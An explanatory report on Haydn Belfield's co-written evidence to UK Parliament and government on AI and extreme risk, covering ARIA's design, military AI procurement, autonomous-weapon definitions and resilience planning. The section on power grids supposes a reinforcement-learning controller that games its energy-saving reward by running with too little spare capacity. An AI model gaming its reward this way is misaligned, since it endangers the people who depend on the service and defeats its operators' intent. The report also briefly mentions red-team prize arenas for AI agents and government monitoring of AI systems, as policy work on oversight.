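# Haydn Belfield's evidence to the UK Parliament and government on AI risk

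## Who Belfield is, and how evidence reaches Parliament and government

Haydn Belfield is a researcher on artificial intelligence (AI) governance and international security who moved to the University of Cambridge in 2017, after several years in Labour Party politics. Between 2020 and 2023, he and colleagues sent five pieces of written advice to the UK Parliament and government. Two were about regulating AI, and the others were about the design of a new research agency, the purchase of military systems that contain AI, and national resilience. Each was a response to a public invitation. Parliamentary committees and government departments regularly publish lists of questions that anyone can answer. Most of the advice was motivated by a worry that AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, could do harm on a scale that ordinary government planning leaves out.

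### From Westminster to Cambridge

Belfield came to the subject early. In an interview with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he said that his parents gave him a book for Christmas in 2003 on whether humanity will survive the twenty-first century, *Our Final Century* by the astronomer Martin Rees. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, then worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes using reason and evidence to decide how to help others, and then for several Labour MPs. According to the University of Oxford's profile page *Haydn Belfield*, he was Senior Parliamentary Researcher to a Labour member of the shadow cabinet, the opposition's team of senior spokespeople. He also worked on five campaigns: the 2015 general election, two leadership contests, and the referendums on Scottish independence and EU membership. He said they all "went pretty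 disastrously for Labour". In 2016 he worked part-time for the Global Priorities Project at Oxford, where he co-wrote a report on existential risk and diplomacy for the Finnish government.

As a parliamentary researcher, Belfield would have spent much of his week turning other people's documents into questions and speeches, so he knew the kind of reader he would later write for. His party connections probably helped him less, because all five submissions went in under Conservative governments.

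In January 2017 Belfield became Research Associate and Academic Project Manager at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a post that combined research with running the centre. CSER tripled in size while he was there. He began a doctorate at Oxford on why some arms control regimes succeed and others fail, and what AI governance might learn from them. He was also a lead author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a long multi-author report on verifiable claims, which are statements by a developer about a system's safety that outsiders can check. Parts of that report reappear in the advice to government.

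Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded CSER in 2012. Its researchers study risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including risks from AI, biology and the environment. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), also at Cambridge, studies AI specifically. Some people work at both centres. Belfield held an LCFI fellowship alongside his CSER job, and the University of Cambridge's page *Haydn Belfield* describes him as a CSER researcher but gives LCFI as his department. The list of authors on a submission is therefore a better guide to who wrote it than the centre's name at the top. The Cambridge repository's entry for the defence submission, *Written Evidence*, lists two private sponsors, the Casey & Family Foundation and Matthew Wage.

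All five submissions date from these years at Cambridge. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), which he dated September 2024, more than a year after the last submission, still gave LCFI as his affiliation.

### Extreme, catastrophic and existential risk

The authors had to explain the field's vocabulary to officials. The broadest term, *extreme risk*, includes global catastrophic risks and existential risks. Toby Ord, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Angus Mercer defined extreme risks as "high-impact threats with a global reach" in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* (2022).

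The fullest definitions in any of Belfield's submissions come from the one to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government business. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) defined a *global catastrophic risk* as one that could bring significant loss of life or value across the globe. They said researchers have not settled where the category begins, and reported two thresholds from the literature, more than 10 million deaths or the loss of at least 10% of humanity. The second is roughly 800 million people, some eighty times the first. They also said that nobody alive has experienced such an event, which is true for the higher threshold but hardly for the lower, since the Second World War killed several times 10 million people.

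An *existential risk* threatens human extinction, or what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential. Humanity could recover from a global catastrophe, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population, but an existential catastrophe would leave no survivors, or survivors who could never regain what they lost. This means that none has ever happened, and there is no track record from which to estimate the odds. Maas and colleagues did not keep strictly to this definition. A few lines later they applied the term to any risk of "human extinction or civilisational collapse", although a collapsed civilisation might recover. The stricter definition is more useful because it keeps existential risks distinct from global catastrophes.

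*Democratising Risk*, a critique from within the field, objects that any definition based on loss of value, including Bostrom's, ties researchers to one group's idea of what is valuable. It proposes studying how catastrophes happen separately from the ethical question of whether extinction is bad. The objection is strongest when someone justifies a policy by the value of a far future that most voters have never considered. It is weaker against advice on pandemics or faulty weapons, because the case for preventing deaths needs no special theory of value.

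### Two ways of being asked

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that scrutinises government but cannot make law or spend money. For example, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which dealt with AI, examines "the expenditure, administration and policy" of the science department, according to its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). To open an inquiry, a committee chooses a subject and publishes questions. People submit answers as *written evidence*, which the committee normally publishes under their names with a reference number. It then questions a smaller number of witnesses in person, publishes the transcripts and writes a report.

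A House of Lords committee asked six main questions in its inquiry into large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that learn to produce text). They ranged from how the models would develop over three years to how the UK's approach compared with that of the EU, the US and China. The UK Parliament's *Large language models* page gives the deadline for submissions as 5 September 2023. Submissions are numbered up to 120, so any one researcher's evidence is one of many.

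By convention, though not by statute, ministers reply to a committee's report within about two months, but they often take longer. Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, dates a Lords committee's report on risk planning to 3 December 2021 and the government's response to 17 March 2022. Ministers address their replies to the committee and its recommendations, so a witness whose idea the committee leaves out of its report can expect no answer from government. Some inquiries produce no report. The Defence Committee's inquiry into procurement, to which Belfield contributed, ran from March 2020 to December 2022, but the UK Parliament's *Defence industrial policy* record lists only one publication, an item of correspondence.

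A government department usually issues a *consultation* or *call for evidence* because it is about to settle a policy, which puts respondents closer to the decision. But the department controls the whole process. It writes the questions, reads the answers and decides what to disclose about them. English courts expect a public body that consults to consider the responses conscientiously, but it need not follow them or reply to each respondent.

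The Cabinet Office's *Resilience Strategy Call for Evidence* (2021) is a fair example. It ran from 13 July to 27 September, and officials promised to publish a response by 27 December. The Cabinet Office's *Public Response to Resilience Strategy* (2021) says that the contributions "have been used to inform policy development", which would be true even if officials had made only very slight use of them. The Cambridge group received only an anonymous-looking code for its answers, and published the full text itself so that others could debate it.

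### The submissions that carry his name

Belfield is credited as an author on five UK submissions. The earliest with a firm date is from July 2020, when Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton advised MPs on a British version of ARPA, the American agency that funds high-risk research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Written Evidence* on defence, from the same year, names no individuals on its web page, but Maas and colleagues credit it in their bibliography to Belfield, Amritha Jayanti and Shahar Avin. The evidence on AI governance (GAI0094) went to an inquiry that opened on 20 October 2022, according to the UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2023). The MPs cited this evidence in their 2023 interim report.

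| Date | Recipient | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | Nick Bostrom, Sam Hilton | A new research funding agency |
| 2020 | House of Commons Defence Committee | Amritha Jayanti, Shahar Avin | Buying military systems that contain AI |
| 27 September 2021 | Cabinet Office | Matthijs Maas, Diane Cooke, Tom Hobson, Lalitha Sundaram, Lara Mani, Jess Whittlestone, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | The National Resilience Strategy |
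| 2022 or 2023 | House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (the Science and Technology Committee under its later name) | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin, Giulio Corsi, José Hernández-Orallo | Governance of AI |
| 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Colleagues (joint response) | The white paper on AI regulation |

Belfield wrote none of these alone, and his share of the work varied. Maas led the resilience submission, and the other seven authors contributed equally and listed their names in random order, so no sentence in it can be taken as Belfield's personal opinion. The authors also said they spoke for themselves and not for everyone at CSER.

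Several similar documents do not belong in the table. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, gave the Lords committee on risk planning CSER's collective view of extreme risk, but Belfield did not co-write it. Whittlestone co-wrote separate evidence to the Commons inquiry on AI after moving to a think tank, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* page records. *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, by Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues including Belfield, was a published comment on a finished strategy, not an answer to a request for evidence. Belfield also co-wrote a response on AI to the European Commission, which is not a UK body. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) lists the witnesses to its inquiry, including each co-author of a joint submission,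 and neither Belfield nor CSER nor LCFI is among them.

### What counts as influence

This report treats a submission as having influenced policy only if a committee or department cites it or acknowledges taking up one of its proposals. It does not count a later policy that merely resembles a recommendation. Resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because ministers may already have been planning the policy or others may have recommended the same thing.

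Belfield's work shows why the narrow test is needed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists him as a co-author of *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on extreme risks from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and the Cabinet Office submission repeats several of the report's proposals with credit. If the government had then adopted one of them, nobody outside government could have told whether the report, the submission or a conversation had led to the decision.

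The MPs quoted GAI0094 in their interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The submission said the UK could influence the worldwide discussion of AI rules and "act as a bridge between different systems". A footnote names all five authors. The committee also urged the government to invite as many countries as possible to its planned AI safety summit, and to set up a separate forum for like-minded democracies. The first proposal fits the idea of the UK as a bridge better than the second, but the MPs credited neither to the Cambridge group. The quotation shows that the committee read the evidence and thought a line worth repeating, but not that the evidence changed a recommendation.

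Citations can also make evidence look more persuasive than it was. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported that the Lords' report on risk planning cited its scholars, including SJ Beard, who wanted work on future risks to be transparent and open to challenge. But Rees, CSER's founder, and Des Browne, one of its research affiliates, both sat on that committee, as CSER noted during the inquiry. The peers may well have cited the evidence on its merits, but a citation from a committee that includes the centre's founder is a weaker endorsement than one from a committee with no ties to the centre.

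The citation test can also miss real influence, more often with government departments than with parliamentary committees. MPs footnote their sources, but officials who take an idea from a consultation response seldom record where they found it. Belfield's university profiles also mention advice to the UK government that may have left no public record. A missing citation is therefore a stronger sign that his evidence failed to influence Parliament than that it failed to influence the government.

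## Evidence to MPs in 2020: a new research agency and the buying of military AI

In the March 2020 Budget, the UK government promised at least £800 million for a new research agency modelled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, originally ARPA), the Pentagon body that funded the early internet. DARPA hires programme managers for a few years at a time, gives them money and wide freedom, and accepts that many of their projects will fail. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, had championed a British version, but ministers had not explained what it was for. The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry, and Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton sent their advice in July 2020. As a civil servant, Hilton had led the team responsible for civil nuclear safety policy, according to CSER's *Sam Hilton* page.

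### Why extreme risks suit a high-risk funder

Ministers wanted the agency to pick fields in which the UK could lead the world. Belfield and his co-authors proposed that it also work on low-probability, highly destructive risks. They argued that nobody knows in advance which defences against a new threat will work, so the research needs a funder that can tolerate failures. Covid-19 had just shown how badly prepared the country was, and they thought it had opened an "unusually tractable window" for moving money towards such risks.

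"Risk" in this argument means both the chance that a project will fail and the chance that it will succeed and cause harm. An agency that tolerates failed projects may well be the right one to pay for pandemic defences, but it won't necessarily be careful with successful projects, which could be dangerous if they make a pathogen easier to engineer. Belfield and his co-authors clearly saw this, because they proposed checks on harmful successes as well as on failures.

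They named biological risks, risks from AI, and forecasting as the three focus areas, with the most suggestions for biological risks. Existing responses to a new disease are either quick, like distancing, or highly effective, like vaccines, and they wanted technology that was both. Their ideas included sequencing that can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for, better masks and ventilation, and software that screens orders for synthetic DNA.

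On forecasting, they recommended numerical predictions that could be proved wrong, public prediction markets, and tournaments of the kind proposed by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They admired the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official economic forecaster, for publishing an annual review of its own errors. An agency could not review forecasts of extinction this way, because the forecasters would never see a result. It would have to score them on nearer-term questions and hope that their skill carries over.

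### Testing and proving AI systems

The authors listed nine kinds of AI research, from crop disease diagnosis to spotting deepfakes and securing the supply of chips. They gave one line to forecasting the progress and consequences of AI. They explained only two items at any length, both about how to be confident that an AI system will behave as it should.

One of the nine items was testing and assurance for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. Engineers who certify an autopilot write down what it should do and check the code against that description. A deep learning system has no comparable code to check, because its behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted during training. It can pass every test and then fail on an input slightly different from those tested. Attackers can also design such inputs, and resistance to these "adversarial examples" was another of the nine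 items. The authors said that deep learning often cannot be used in safety-critical or military systems for this reason, and they wanted better methods before anyone deployed it there.

The other was formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system will operate as intended. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, not only the cases that somebody tested. But someone has to define the intended behaviour in mathematics, which is feasible for a rule such as "two trains never occupy the same section of track" and much harder for "the chatbot never gives harmful advice". The authors expected a gap between verification research and its practical use, but did not say how the agency should close it.

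### The safeguards

Belfield and his co-authors saw ARPA in the 1960s as a warning, because programme officers acting alone could create chemical defoliants like Agent Orange. They wanted the British agency to have a permanent mechanism for ethical, legal and societal issues, which would review every proposal, follow the research and advise on how to publish the results.

Before a project began, staff would also hold a "pre-mortem" and ask whether they might regret developing the technology. The test was whether the harm from misuse by bad actors, or from possession by competitors, would outweigh the good from the agency's own use. A hard case would be the evidence's own stretch goal for DNA screening, which was to predict from sequence data alone whether a novel pathogen would cause disease. A screening company could use that tool to refuse a dangerous order, but an attacker could also use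 it to check a design.

The review mechanism would flag concerns but had no stated power to stop a programme. Programme managers would be "singularly responsible for funding decisions", and although the director could end programmes quickly, Belfield and his co-authors meant this for unsuccessful ones. A manager determined to go ahead could probably do so. They accepted this in exchange for speed, which is defensible for battery research but much less so for research on pathogens.

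The remaining safeguards were about value for money. Around 25% of a programme's budget would normally go on measuring success, a figure from William Bonvillian, an expert on DARPA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That takes a lot of money from research, but the authors wanted several teams to pursue the same goal in parallel, and picking a winner requires a fair comparison. IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' equivalent of DARPA, spends about half the budget of its prize contests on evaluation. The authors also asked for at least ten years of committed funding, so that some projects could mature before anyone judged them.

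### What MPs wanted and what ministers built

The committee reported in February 2021. According to *Cummings's UK ARPA vision is 'brand in search of a product'* (Dunton, 2021), the MPs backed the agency but said its budget would cover two central missions at most. They also wanted it to serve one clear client, probably a government department, as DARPA serves the Pentagon. They agreed with the Cambridge and Oxford evidence about autonomy and patience, and expected results to take 10 to 15 years.

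Bostrom and his co-authors differed widely from the MPs on the agency's focus. They had proposed three areas and then added others, including supervolcanoes, solar flares and human cognitive enhancement, and they expected the agency to have several customers. Extreme risks fit the MPs' model badly because no single department is responsible for them. A health department might buy a vaccine, for example, but no department has a budget for surviving a nuclear winter.

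Belfield and his co-authors had recommended consulting three experts, including Bonvillian. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) shows that he appeared at the inquiry's first hearing. This is weak evidence of their influence, because anyone looking for an authority on DARPA would have found him without their help.

Ministers rejected the MPs' main advice. Research Professional News reported that the science minister, Amanda Solloway, defended an "open mission", and Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on that basis in 2022. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), ARIA had £1 billion over five years, against $4 billion a year for DARPA. Five years is half the funding period Belfield and his co-authors had asked for, although the ARIA Act bars ministers from dissolving the agency in its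 first ten years.

Ilan Gur, ARIA's founding chief executive, told the same hearing that the agency's programme directors publish their plans early, invite criticism, and must deal with ethical questions before they get a budget. He said a programme on cooling the climate also has an outside oversight committee, whose members can see all project information and voice concerns publicly at any time. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP, asked whether they could stop a project. Gur said they could not, because a committee with that power would become conservative and go for "the lowest common denominator". The committee is close to the 2020 proposal and has the same weakness, but its members' freedom to object in public gives them more leverage than private warnings would.

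### ARIA's work on AI safety

ARIA's main AI safety programme, *Safeguarded AI*, is about formal verification and has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's page on it. In the original design, people would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of what must never happen there. An AI system would then produce a controller for the grid and a "proof certificate", an argument that the controller meets the specification within the model. A computer can check the certificate quickly, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. The proof guarantees very little if the model of the grid is wrong.

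ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* explains that the programme's directors have since moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building verification tools, because general AI models had improved faster than they expected. They had also come to doubt that countries would agree in time to put such checks between AI systems and the world. Since May 2026 the programme has focused on cybersecurity, aiming to have fleets of AI agents write software and prove it correct. It was still taking applications in autumn 2026.

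A newer ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, studies how AI agents can deal with each other securely. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) describes a public arena where anyone can attack or defend such systems for a share of a multi-million-pound prize pool. Belfield and his co-authors had also recommended prizes in 2020, and said they were about ten times as cost-effective as ordinary projects.

None of this shows that the submission influenced ARIA. Formal verification was already an established field, and the submission covered it in only three sentences. ARIA's page credits the vision to David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, and does not mention the submission. The agency also chooses its subjects by hiring directors and letting them develop their own ideas, so a list sent to MPs years earlier had little chance of shaping them. Hilton also had another way to bring his ideas to Westminster,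 since he ran the secretariat of a parliamentary group on future generations from 2019 to 2021, according to his *APPG for Future Generations past impact review*.

Project-by-project review would not catch a problem that has since arisen with ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, who accepted a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic and intended to keep his ARIA post. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about it. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information.

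### Buying military AI too early

In 2020, Belfield, Amritha Jayanti and Shahar Avin wrote to the Commons Defence Committee about the Ministry of Defence (MoD) buying military AI. They expected many of the systems that the MoD would buy over the next five to ten years to contain machine learning, and worried that it would buy them "prematurely", before they were safe, secure and technically ready. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published an executive summary of their evidence, and the 2021 submission to the Cabinet Office repeated the main points.

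They blamed the market as much as the ministry. Private companies lead in AI, and a handful of multinationals dominate the research and infrastructure. Products go out of date quickly, so most of those on sale are new, and few developers work to military standards of security. Officials may therefore lack the skills to judge what they are buying. Public debate about safe autonomous weapons concentrates on the soldier who operates them, but many of the important decisions are made before the soldier uses them.

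The first of the four recommendations was to improve the assessment of systemic risk in procurement. The summary gives no example, but if ten kinds of vehicle used the same image-recognition software, one flaw could disable them all at once, and a buyer who examined each vehicle separately would miss it.

The authors also wanted clear lines of responsibility, so that senior officials would answer for errors in the procurement chain and have a reason to prevent them. Peers later heard similar complaints, and a Lords committee's summary, reproduced by Wired-Gov, described MoD procurement as lacking accountability and overly bureaucratic. The objection to personal responsibility is that officials who fear blame buy nothing new. A member of the Defence Committee complained in 2025 that the MoD was "not comfortable with rapid change, risk or experimentation", as Parallel Parliament's *Developing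 AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025) records. Slow procurement does not answer the authors' concern about haste, because a ministry can take ten years to buy a ship and still fail to test its software. Personal responsibility would help only if officials also had to answer for needless delay.

Their third proposal was to write flexible procurement rules, since international standards on autonomous systems were likely to change. Weapons stay in service for decades, so a system that is acceptable on delivery may not be acceptable later. Fourth, they asked the MoD to update its definition of lethal autonomous weapons and bring the UK into line with its allies. The Defence Committee closed its inquiry without a report, so ministers never had to reply to any of the four proposals.

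### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The MoD's definition, quoted by Army Technology, requires an autonomous weapon to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The Pentagon sets a much lower threshold, counting a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The Harpy, an Israeli drone, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes. It is autonomous by the American definition because nobody approves the particular target, but not by the British one, because it understands nothing about its commander's intent. The MoD's alternative category was an "automated" system, whose outcome can always be predicted. The Harpy hardly fits that category either, since its operator cannot know which radar will be switched on.

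No weapon in service in 2020 understood intent in any ordinary sense, so the British category of autonomous weapons was practically empty. The campaign group Article 36 pointed out in *Lords AI committee* that the UK could therefore acquire weapons that choose their own targets without acceptable human control, and none of them would count as autonomous. AI agents that follow broad instructions have since made the British threshold less far-fetched, but it still depends on how clever a weapon is, when the concern is whether a person decided to use force.

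The authors were not the first to object. A Lords committee had asked in 2018 for a definition in line with other countries', and ministers replied that states negotiating at the UN had not agreed on one, according to Parallel Parliament. The authors hoped in 2020 that the Integrated Review, the government's coming review of security and foreign policy, would settle the matter, but it did not. After it came out, the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was still asking, in *The UK's Integrated Review and the Risk of AI Weapons* (2021), whether the policy had changed, not least because the head of the armed forces had speculated about an army with 30,000 robots. In 2022 the MoD said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable, but did not say what involvement was appropriate in which context.

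### The Lords committee and the government's refusal

In 2023, Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, told a new Lords committee on AI in weapons that the UK was a bit of an "international outlier" (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). But he had noticed some movement in the UK's position. At UN talks that spring, British diplomats had endorsed a document that described autonomous weapons in much the same terms as the Americans and the Red Cross used.

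Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at CSER, was less interested in definitions. She said that treaty negotiations almost never begin with one and that states agree on terms by bargaining. This is a fair challenge to the 2020 recommendation for diplomacy, but it matters less for procurement, where officials need to know now which purchases require extra scrutiny.

The peers sided with those who wanted a definition. By then the UK had no operational definition, according to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, and the committee urged the government to adopt one that would last. CSER had some access to the committee, whose members had visited the centre that June and included Des Browne, the CSER affiliate who had also sat on the risk planning committee. But the recommendation could as plausibly have come from the 2018 report, which was a more obvious source for peers.

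The government refused in February 2024. The MoD had told the committee that an overly narrow definition could go out of date and hinder international talks. In its reply, the government said its priority was "to maximise our military capability in the face of growing threats", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. Although the peers had heard otherwise, the government also said that its existing risk management had clear lines of accountability.

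The worry about going out of date is reasonable for a definition tied to a particular technology, but weak against one based on what the weapon does. The American definition dates from 2012, and the Pentagon barely changed it when it revised its policy in 2023. A functional definition would be awkward for the MoD for a different reason. One witness told the peers that their definition would cover air defences on warships, protection systems on tanks and even mines, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Ministers would have to admit that the UK already owns autonomous weapons and explain which kinds it considers acceptable. The 2020 authors wanted procurement officials to have that discussion before they bought more.

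When the Lords debated the reply in April 2024, one peer said, "I hear what the Government say, but I am not convinced" (Parallel Parliament, 2024). The Conservatives lost office that July, and the Labour ministers who replaced them are not bound by their refusal.

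## Evidence to the Cabinet Office in 2021: AI in national resilience planning

The British government keeps a classified list of the disasters it considers most serious, the National Security Risk Assessment, and publishes a shorter version as the National Risk Register. In 2021 the register covered only the next two years. Officials judged each risk by its likelihood and by the harm it would do in a "reasonable worst case scenario", and departments and local emergency planners used the results. Covid-19 had exposed this method's limits, because officials had estimated in the 2017 register that a new infectious disease would kill up to 100 people.

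In July 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the public what should go in its planned National Resilience Strategy, which would set goals for 2030. Eight CSER researchers, led by Matthijs Maas and including Belfield, replied on 27 September. They liked most of the plan but objected strongly to one paragraph.

### Which risks are too unlikely to plan for?

Officials accepted that some improbable disasters need special plans, and the Cabinet Office named AI as one possible source of them, along with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But they wrote that it might "not be practicable" for government to plan for "statistically unlikely" existential risks. They expected research centres such as CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to monitor these risks and report any change in their likelihood. Maas and colleagues called this position untenable and asked what the government would do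 if a centre reported that a risk had suddenly grown. In 2024, Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, one of the two centres named as monitors.

Five days before the authors replied, the government had promised in its National AI Strategy to take seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work but pursues goals they did not intend. Another part of government, however, thought it might be unable to plan for this kind of risk.

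The authors pointed out that governments already plan for very unlikely events. The chance of a large asteroid strike in the next century is perhaps one in a million, yet NASA and the European Space Agency both run planetary defence programmes. The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because astronomers can find asteroids and calculate their paths decades ahead, which makes planning practical whatever the odds. Nobody can track a future AI system in the same way.

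The authors conceded that supernovae may be too rare to plan for, but argued that many other risks look small in any one year and become large over a lifetime.

### From 1.17% a year to 60% in a lifetime

Their main example was nuclear war. They reported models that put its yearly chance as high as 1.17%, and said that a child born in 2021 would then have a nearly 60% chance of living through one. If p is the chance of war in any one year, the chance of avoiding war that year is 1 − p, and the chance of avoiding it for n years running is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one war is what remains:

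1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The authors did not say how long a lifetime they assumed, but 77 years fits. Raising 0.9883 to the 77th power gives about 0.404, which leaves a 59.6% chance of war. Adding up the yearly chances would give 90%, which is too high because it counts a lifetime with two wars twice.

| Yearly chance | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 77 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 59.6% |
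| 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 7.4% |

A register with a two-year horizon makes this kind of risk look minor, which is the best point in the authors' argument.

The formula assumes that the danger is the same every year, which is false, since 1962 was more dangerous than 1995. But the result depends almost entirely on the average danger, so someone who lived through 38 years at double the rate and 39 years with no risk would still face a 59% chance. One war would change the odds of the next, but that doesn't affect the result because the formula only covers whether a first war happens.

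The result depends much more on whether 1.17% is right, and the authors offered it as an upper figure. Uncertainty about the rate also lowers the answer. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1.17% or 0.1%, the lifetime chance is the average of the two results, about 34%. The chance of getting from the end of 1945 to 2021 without a nuclear war was about 41% at 1.17% and about 93% at 0.1%. That outcome was therefore a little over twice as likely at the lower rate, which is weak evidence for that rate.

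A larger gap in the argument is that the government's paragraph was about existential risks, while the 60% figure is the chance of a nuclear war, which humanity could survive. If one such war in a hundred ended in extinction, the yearly chance of extinction would be about 0.01%, and the lifetime chance just under 1%. That would still be thousands of times the asteroid figure, so the conclusion would hold.

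The authors gave no comparable figure for AI, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. Their other reply works better for AI because planners can act on it without a probability. They wanted officials to stop ranking extreme risks by likelihood alone and to ask which systems society depends on, how a failure would spread, and which safeguards would have to fail first. They also stressed prevention, since nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, and most of their AI proposals were meant to detect problems early or prevent them.

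### Claims that outsiders can check

The first AI proposal was for the government to invest in methods that would let outsiders check developers' claims that their systems are safe and robust, especially for AI in critical national infrastructure. Buyers usually have no way to verify such claims. The proposal came from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report on verifiable claims of which Belfield was a lead author.

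If a water company bought an AI system to set chemical doses, an independent auditor could inspect the developer's records and tests. A red team, hired to attack the system, could feed it false sensor readings. The developer could offer bounties to outsiders who find safety flaws, and share incident reports so other water companies can learn from them. An audit trail would record how the developer built the system and what the system did in use, so investigators could reconstruct a failure.

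The authors also wanted precise measurement of compute, which would help outsiders check a developer's account of how much computing power went into a model. The later idea of compute thresholds depends on such measurement.

All these methods test only the claims that a developer chooses to make, and a developer will prefer claims that are easy to prove. An excellent audit trail, for example, could show how a system poisoned a town without helping to prevent the poisoning. Infrastructure is a sensible place to start using these methods because its regulators can decide which claims a supplier has to prove.

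### Monitoring by central government

The submission's eight authors thought governments learned about AI too slowly and informally, mostly by calling in experts. They wanted permanent monitoring instead, and took the details from a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone, one of the eight, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Officials would follow systems already in use, look for harms, and develop better measures of the systems' effects on society. They would also track research through publications, benchmarks (standard tests of what a system can do) and open-source data, and judge how close a new ability was to practical use. Maas and colleagues predicted that without this monitoring, AI would cause harm that the government had no tools to address, surprises would lead to hurried laws, and companies would pay for measurement schemes that suited their own interests.

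They wanted central government to run most of this work so that everyone measured the same things in the same way. Universities and companies could do some of it under contract, but officials would set the objectives and keep the core datasets. They considered monitoring less intrusive than regulation because it would let ministers act early and narrowly.

The weak point was access to unreleased models. Publications and public benchmarks reveal little about them, and the authors did not propose requiring developers to report them. The AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, does some of the testing the authors had in mind, but it too began by relying on companies' cooperation.

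### Power grids and nuclear weapons

Private companies own much of the UK's critical national infrastructure, and the authors said nobody was monitoring the development of AI in the private sector. They recommended statutory standards for how operators develop and use AI, and said regulators should audit operators and enforce a minimum level of safety.

They were particularly wary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A grid controller rewarded for saving energy might learn to run with too little spare capacity for a storm. They also cited the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents", in which small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. An automatic fail-safe can make this worse if it leads staff to trust the machine over their own judgement. Operators may sometimes need to cut a service briefly to stop a failure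 spreading, so the authors wanted the network to have enough spare capacity to make that tolerable.

The Cabinet Office reported that many other respondents also favoured "appropriate resilience standards", and that 93% of those who answered the question thought infrastructure could be more resilient.

The authors wanted a firm rule that the UK should keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications, the network that detects an attack and carries orders to launch, and should persuade other states to do the same. They took this from *Future Proof*, in which Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) and their contributors argued that automation raises the risk of accidental launch without proportional benefits. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, but an automated system might have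 passed the warning on.

A promise of this kind is hard to make convincing, because no state will let a rival inspect its launch software. Ord and colleagues asked the Ministry of Defence to work out how the UK could make its commitment credible. They also wanted a public promise not to hack the nuclear command systems of states that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This promise would not cover India, Pakistan or Israel, which never signed. In 2022 the ministry said it would keep human political control of British nuclear weapons whatever use it made of AI. This is a weaker commitment, because it allows AI to analyse the warnings a prime minister would act on.

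### What came from *Future Proof*

*Future Proof* had come out in June 2021, with estimated costs for many of its proposals. Belfield and Whittlestone had both contributed to it, so the submission partly repeated their earlier work.

| Proposal in the submission | Main origin | Yearly cost in *Future Proof* |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable claims about AI systems | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* | None given |
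| Monitoring of AI progress | *Future Proof*, AI chapter, with detail from Whittlestone and Clark | £600,000 |
| More technical AI experts in government | *Future Proof*, AI chapter | £1.5 million |
| Lifetime stress-testing of AI security | *Future Proof*, AI chapter | £200,000 |
| No AI in nuclear command | *Future Proof*, AI chapter | None given |
| A safety authority for defence software | *Future Proof*, risk management chapter | £5 million |
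| Free computing for safety and socially beneficial uses | *Future Proof*, research funding chapter | £35 million |
| Statutory standards for AI in infrastructure | The submission itself | None given |

The submission also repeated the 2020 request for a new definition of autonomous weapons, which *Future Proof* had taken up as well.

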